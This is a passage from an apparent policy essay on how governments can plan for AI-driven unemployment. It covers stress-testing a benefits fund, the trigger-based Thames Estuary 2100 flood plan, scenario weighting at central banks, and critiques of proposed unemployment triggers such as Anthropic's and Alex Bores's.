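The plan fails when the unemployment rate multiplied by the share of unemployed people who draw benefits exceeds about 3.8%. If 30% draw benefits, the money lasts until unemployment reaches almost 13%. If 60% do, it runs out at 6.4%, a rate many states have reached in ordinary recessions. The plan is therefore as sensitive to the state's eligibility rules as to AI, and officials can work this out without choosing a growth forecast. A state that widened eligibility would need a larger reserve.

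This method starts with a policy and searches for futures in which it fails, whereas scenario planners usually choose their futures before they look at a policy. Bank supervisors do something similar in reverse stress tests, which work backwards from a bank's losses to the events that could cause them. The search can find only failures that the model can produce. In the benefits example, it would miss a lasting fall in the number of people looking for work, because the formula counts only the unemployed.

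### Plans that change with measurements

An adaptive plan settles some decisions now and ties the rest to triggers, which are measured thresholds set in advance at which a prepared policy takes effect. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London and the land downriver from tidal floods, has worked roughly this way since 2012. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* estimates that the plan benefits 1.42 million people, whose homes are worth £321 billion.

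Climate London (2021) lists the plan's thresholds:

- The Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river, closes 50 times a year on average.
- The water level with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year passes 6.5 metres above the national datum (roughly mean sea level) at the Barrier.
- The same measure passes 5.24 metres at Southend, near the river's mouth.

The agency must complete each improvement before the river reaches the threshold for it, so it forecasts when that will happen and subtracts the construction time. An early planning paper, *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, put the options on a timeline to 2180, with a decision point and a lead time for each. The plan therefore still needs forecasts, but a wrong forecast mostly changes when the agency acts. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that simulates future closures under many combinations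 of tides, storms and river flows. Its results led planners to adjust a critical deadline.

Regular reviews keep the plan current. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the first review, found the estuary changing much as predicted and did not change the timing. By 2021 the agency had found that sea level rise had accelerated and that defences were deteriorating faster. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that it also corrected an error in its figures, roughly halving the expected loss of tidal habitat. The agency told a reporter that it will reappraise its options before the 2030 review and make a final decision on the Barrier by 2040, according to an article reproduced in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*.

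An expert quoted in the same article expects the agency to halve closures, partly by no longer closing the Barrier for river floods. That would be sensible, since the limit of 50 exists to leave time for maintenance. But closures would fall while the sea kept rising, so planners who tracked only closures could miss the growing danger. Tracking water levels too guards against this, because changing the operating rules can't lower them.

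In the Netherlands, a standing committee called the Signal Group advises the government's water commissioner every year on whether new developments justify changing the Delta Programme's strategy. The group includes people from the national statistics office and research institutes, and it covers technology and political preferences as well as water. All the areas in the programme expect to adjust their strategies after a 2026 evaluation, so the reviews evidently lead to changes.

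Job losses are a harder case. A trigger is useful only if the government can carry out the policy faster than the damage spreads. Sea levels rise slowly enough to leave decades for planning and building a flood barrier, but American unemployment rose from 3.5% to 14.8% in two months in 2020.

### Weighting scenarios in monetary policy

Central banks have to act on conflicting views of the future every few weeks. Their staff usually produce scenarios without probabilities and, separately, a probability distribution that shows the chance of a recession but not its cause. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, connect the two:

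1. They turn the baseline and each scenario into a distribution around its own central path.
2. They choose a reference distribution for the same variable, such as one from a survey of forecasters.
3. They find the weights, adding up to 100%, at which the mixture of scenarios comes closest to the reference.
4. They look at where the mixture still doesn't fit, which shows what kind of scenario is missing.

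They tested this on the scenarios that Federal Reserve staff wrote in December 2007, just as a severe recession began. One reference distribution came from the New York Fed, which had daily contact with financial markets and put the chance of the economy shrinking over the following year at 25%. The other came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which put that chance at 7%.

| Scenario | Growth in 2008 | Weight, New York Fed as reference | Weight, survey as reference |
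|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3% | 24% | 31% |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 24% | 1% |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 24% | 31% |
| More room to grow | 1.9% | 24% | 31% |
| Three others | 0.9% to 1.6% | 5% | 5% |

The credit crunch's weight depends almost entirely on whose distribution the calculation starts from. Several weights are identical because Adrian and colleagues don't let any scenario outweigh the baseline, so the 24% partly reflects that rule. The most useful result was the poor fit: even with the best weights, the mixture gave a deep recession far less probability than the New York Fed did. The economy shrank by 0.4% in the worst scenario, but it actually shrank by more than 2% over the year.

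A weight measures how much a scenario helps to reproduce the reference, given the other scenarios on the list. Adrian and colleagues caution that it is generally not the scenario's probability. For AI, the obvious reference would be the pooled growth forecast from Karger and colleagues' survey of economists. But the survey capped growth at 10%, so a scenario with 15% growth would get almost no weight, however plausible it was.

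Even if a central bank weighted the scenarios correctly, it would not know which policy to choose. Adrian and colleagues stress that the right policy is not the weighted average of the policies that suit each scenario, because beliefs, policy and outcomes affect one another. If a bank cuts interest rates early because it fears a credit crunch, the crunch becomes less likely, and the bank's original weights no longer apply.

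The invented treasury shows another problem with averaging policies. Its best policy is no preparation in the modest future, staged preparation in the substantial one and the full programme in the extreme one. The treasury spends roughly £0, £5 billion and £50 billion on these policies, judging by their costs in the modest future, where there is little damage to prevent. Weighting those sums by 70%, 25% and 5% gives £3.75 billion, enough for three-quarters of a new benefit system. Staged preparation has a lower expected cost than no preparation or the full programme because the treasury can wait and then respond to what happens. An average of fixed budgets does not include that option.

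### Which AI policies can wait

American politicians have proposed many AI employment policies in 2026. Brookings (2026) calls the result "a soup, not a plan" and sorts the proposals by what they do, from slowing automation to strengthening the safety net. Sorting them by when they are worth doing groups them differently.

| When to act | Policies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Now, under any forecast | Faster benefit systems, better data on AI use, easier entry to licensed jobs | They help in an ordinary recession too |
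| Pass the law now, start on a trigger | Longer benefits, payments to people who don't qualify for them, extra retraining | They cost a lot in a healthy economy and take too long to design in a crisis |
| Study now, adopt only in an extreme future | Basic income, taxes on AI use, public funds that own AI shares, limits on the pace of displacement | They are expensive or harmful if AI's effects are modest |

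The case for the first row is strong because it doesn't depend on AI. Evermore (2026), writing for the National Employment Law Project, an American workers' rights group, argues in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* that governments need not know the scale or pace of displacement before acting. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes the same case for unemployment insurance, which already exists in every American state and pays out whatever the cause of the job loss. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework published in June, notes that many states still run it on old computer systems. During the pandemic, these systems took months to deliver emergency payments and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

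AI's first effects are likely to fall in a gap in unemployment insurance. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, the people affected usually won't qualify because they have never had a job. Anthropic proposes monthly payments for new entrants who have searched without success, but only once unemployment is around 10%. By then, some of them might have been looking for years.

Some policies meant for the extreme future have to start before it arrives. Anthropic wants to give people investment accounts now, partly funded with shares in AI companies, because the accounts need years to grow, though it admits that they would do nothing for someone who loses a job soon. No trigger could start such a policy in time, so a treasury has to judge it by expected cost or regret. Other policies might do harm if they continued too long. Anthropic says that some measures suited to a temporary shock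 could make a permanent one worse by tying income more tightly to employment, so a law that starts them on a trigger should also specify when they end.

### Testing the proposed triggers

Anthropic organises its framework by the unemployment rate. It proposes some policies for unemployment of about 5%, which is close to normal, a larger set for about 10%, and the most radical for unemployment above "historical peaks". It chose this measure because statisticians publish it regularly and people understand it, but it also recommends watching wages and labour force participation. Anthropic sells AI, but its proposal is specific enough for anyone to check against a scenario.

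In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, total unemployment in 2030 is 4.6% in the substantial scenario and 11.9% in the extreme one. The 10% trigger would therefore not fire in the substantial scenario, even though labour's share of income has already fallen by four percentage points. It would fire late in the extreme scenario, where unemployment outside cognitive occupations is only about 2%, so roughly 15% of cognitive workers would already be out of work when the total reached 10%. A trigger of 10% unemployment among cognitive workers would fire when the total was about 7%.

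The highest level is too vague to use. American unemployment peaked at 10.8% in 1982, 14.8% in 2020 and roughly 25% in 1933, and the extreme scenario exceeds only the 1982 peak.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in the 2026 election, proposed direct payments that would start only if AI is shown to replace jobs. Particle.news' *New York Candidate Unveils 'AI Dividend' Tied to Measured Job Loss* lists the possible triggers: a lasting fall in labour force participation, squeezed wages in exposed sectors, or productivity gains without matching job growth. Each could misfire:

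- Participation is likely to fall as the population ages, even if AI progress is slow.
- Average wages can rise while workers suffer. If a law firm stops hiring junior staff, the average pay of those who remain goes up.
- Productivity often grows faster than employment early in a recovery, and statisticians revise the figures for years afterwards.

Requiring proof that AI caused the job losses would add a further delay, because economists still disagree about the cause of today's small effects. Such proof makes sense as a condition for a tax on AI, which would be the wrong response to job losses caused by a pandemic. Requiring it for income support makes little sense, because unemployed people need money whatever caused their layoffs, and unemployment may be rising even if AI isn't the cause.

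**Data lag.** Unemployment figures come out monthly, about a week after the month ends, so the data arrive fairly quickly. Most of the delay comes from setting the trigger as high as 10%, which unemployment would take a year to reach if it rose half a point a month from 4%. A trigger based on how fast the rate is rising would fire months earlier. It would also fire in ordinary downturns, so governments should use it for cheap policies that they can easily reverse.

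Unemployment statistics for a single state are less reliable than national ones, though the problem is smaller than for ten-year job projections. Suppose a state's monthly figure has a typical error of half a percentage point and the trigger is 6.5%. If true unemployment were 5.5% in all fifty states, chance alone would set off the trigger in about one state a month. Averaging three months of data would slow the response, but it would nearly eliminate these false alarms if the errors were independent. In practice the errors carry over from month to month, so averaging helps less.

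Extended Benefits, the existing American programme, has a worse regional problem. Since 1970 it has lengthened payments in states with high unemployment, but Anthropic notes that its triggers can fire late and unevenly. The standard trigger counts only people drawing benefits. A state with strict eligibility rules has fewer of them, so its workers wait longer for the extension. The count must also be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. That works for a recession, but if AI removed jobs permanently, the count would eventually stop rising and the extra payments would end while people were still out of work. A plan from Senator Bennet's office (2024) would have made the federal government pay the programme's whole cost and expanded benefits automatically when the economy weakened.

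**Political reversal.** With a trigger in law, support starts unless politicians vote to stop it. They can still repeal the trigger, and a programme with no recipients yet has few defenders. The opposition is already organised. An opinion article by an AEI scholar, the New York Post's *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026), objects to creating new AI programmes when Washington already spends $1.2 trillion a year on more than ninety programmes for people on low incomes, and warns of a repeat of pandemic fraud. Expanding unemployment insurance would avoid some of that criticism, but NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* notes that bipartisan commissions have recommended the same basic improvements since 1980. For most of these ideas, failure to pass is a greater risk than repeal.

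### Keeping one official baseline

Budget rules need a single baseline. If the OBR and CBO each had three baselines of equal standing, a minister could pick whichever made a policy look affordable, and legislators could not compare two bills costed against different baselines. A single baseline also makes people accountable, because anyone can later compare it with the actual result, as the OBR does with its own borrowing forecasts.

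These are good reasons to keep one baseline for applying the rules, but they don't justify publishing estimates from that baseline alone. A benefit that starts at 10% unemployment costs nothing in a baseline where unemployment stays near 4%. Legislators who saw only that figure could pass the benefit without funding it, then find it unaffordable when it was needed. An alternative costing that assumed higher unemployment, published beside the baseline, would show them how much the benefit could cost.

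Some central banks have gone further and temporarily dropped the baseline. Adrian and colleagues report that the Bank of Canada published two scenarios instead in April 2025, because American trade policy was so uncertain that any single forecast would have looked falsely precise. The Bank of England replaced its baseline with three scenarios in April 2026, during an energy shock. Central banks can do this more easily than treasuries, because they set interest rates again within weeks and no tax law depends on their central forecast.

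The European Central Bank's approach in June 2020 would suit a budget office better. Its staff wrote mild, severe and very severe pandemic scenarios before choosing one as the baseline. Sweden's central bank also publishes the interest rate it would expect to set in each of its scenarios, so the public can see how it would respond. A treasury could likewise publish what it would tax, borrow and pay out in each AI scenario.

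An agency that publishes alternative scenarios may still choose ones that are too mild. In December 2007 the Federal Reserve's staff had seven alternatives to their baseline, and none was as severe as the recession that followed. CBO's less favourable scenarios barely change the ten-year deficit, so they would be of little help to Congress in planning for a future in which a sixth of office workers have lost their jobs.
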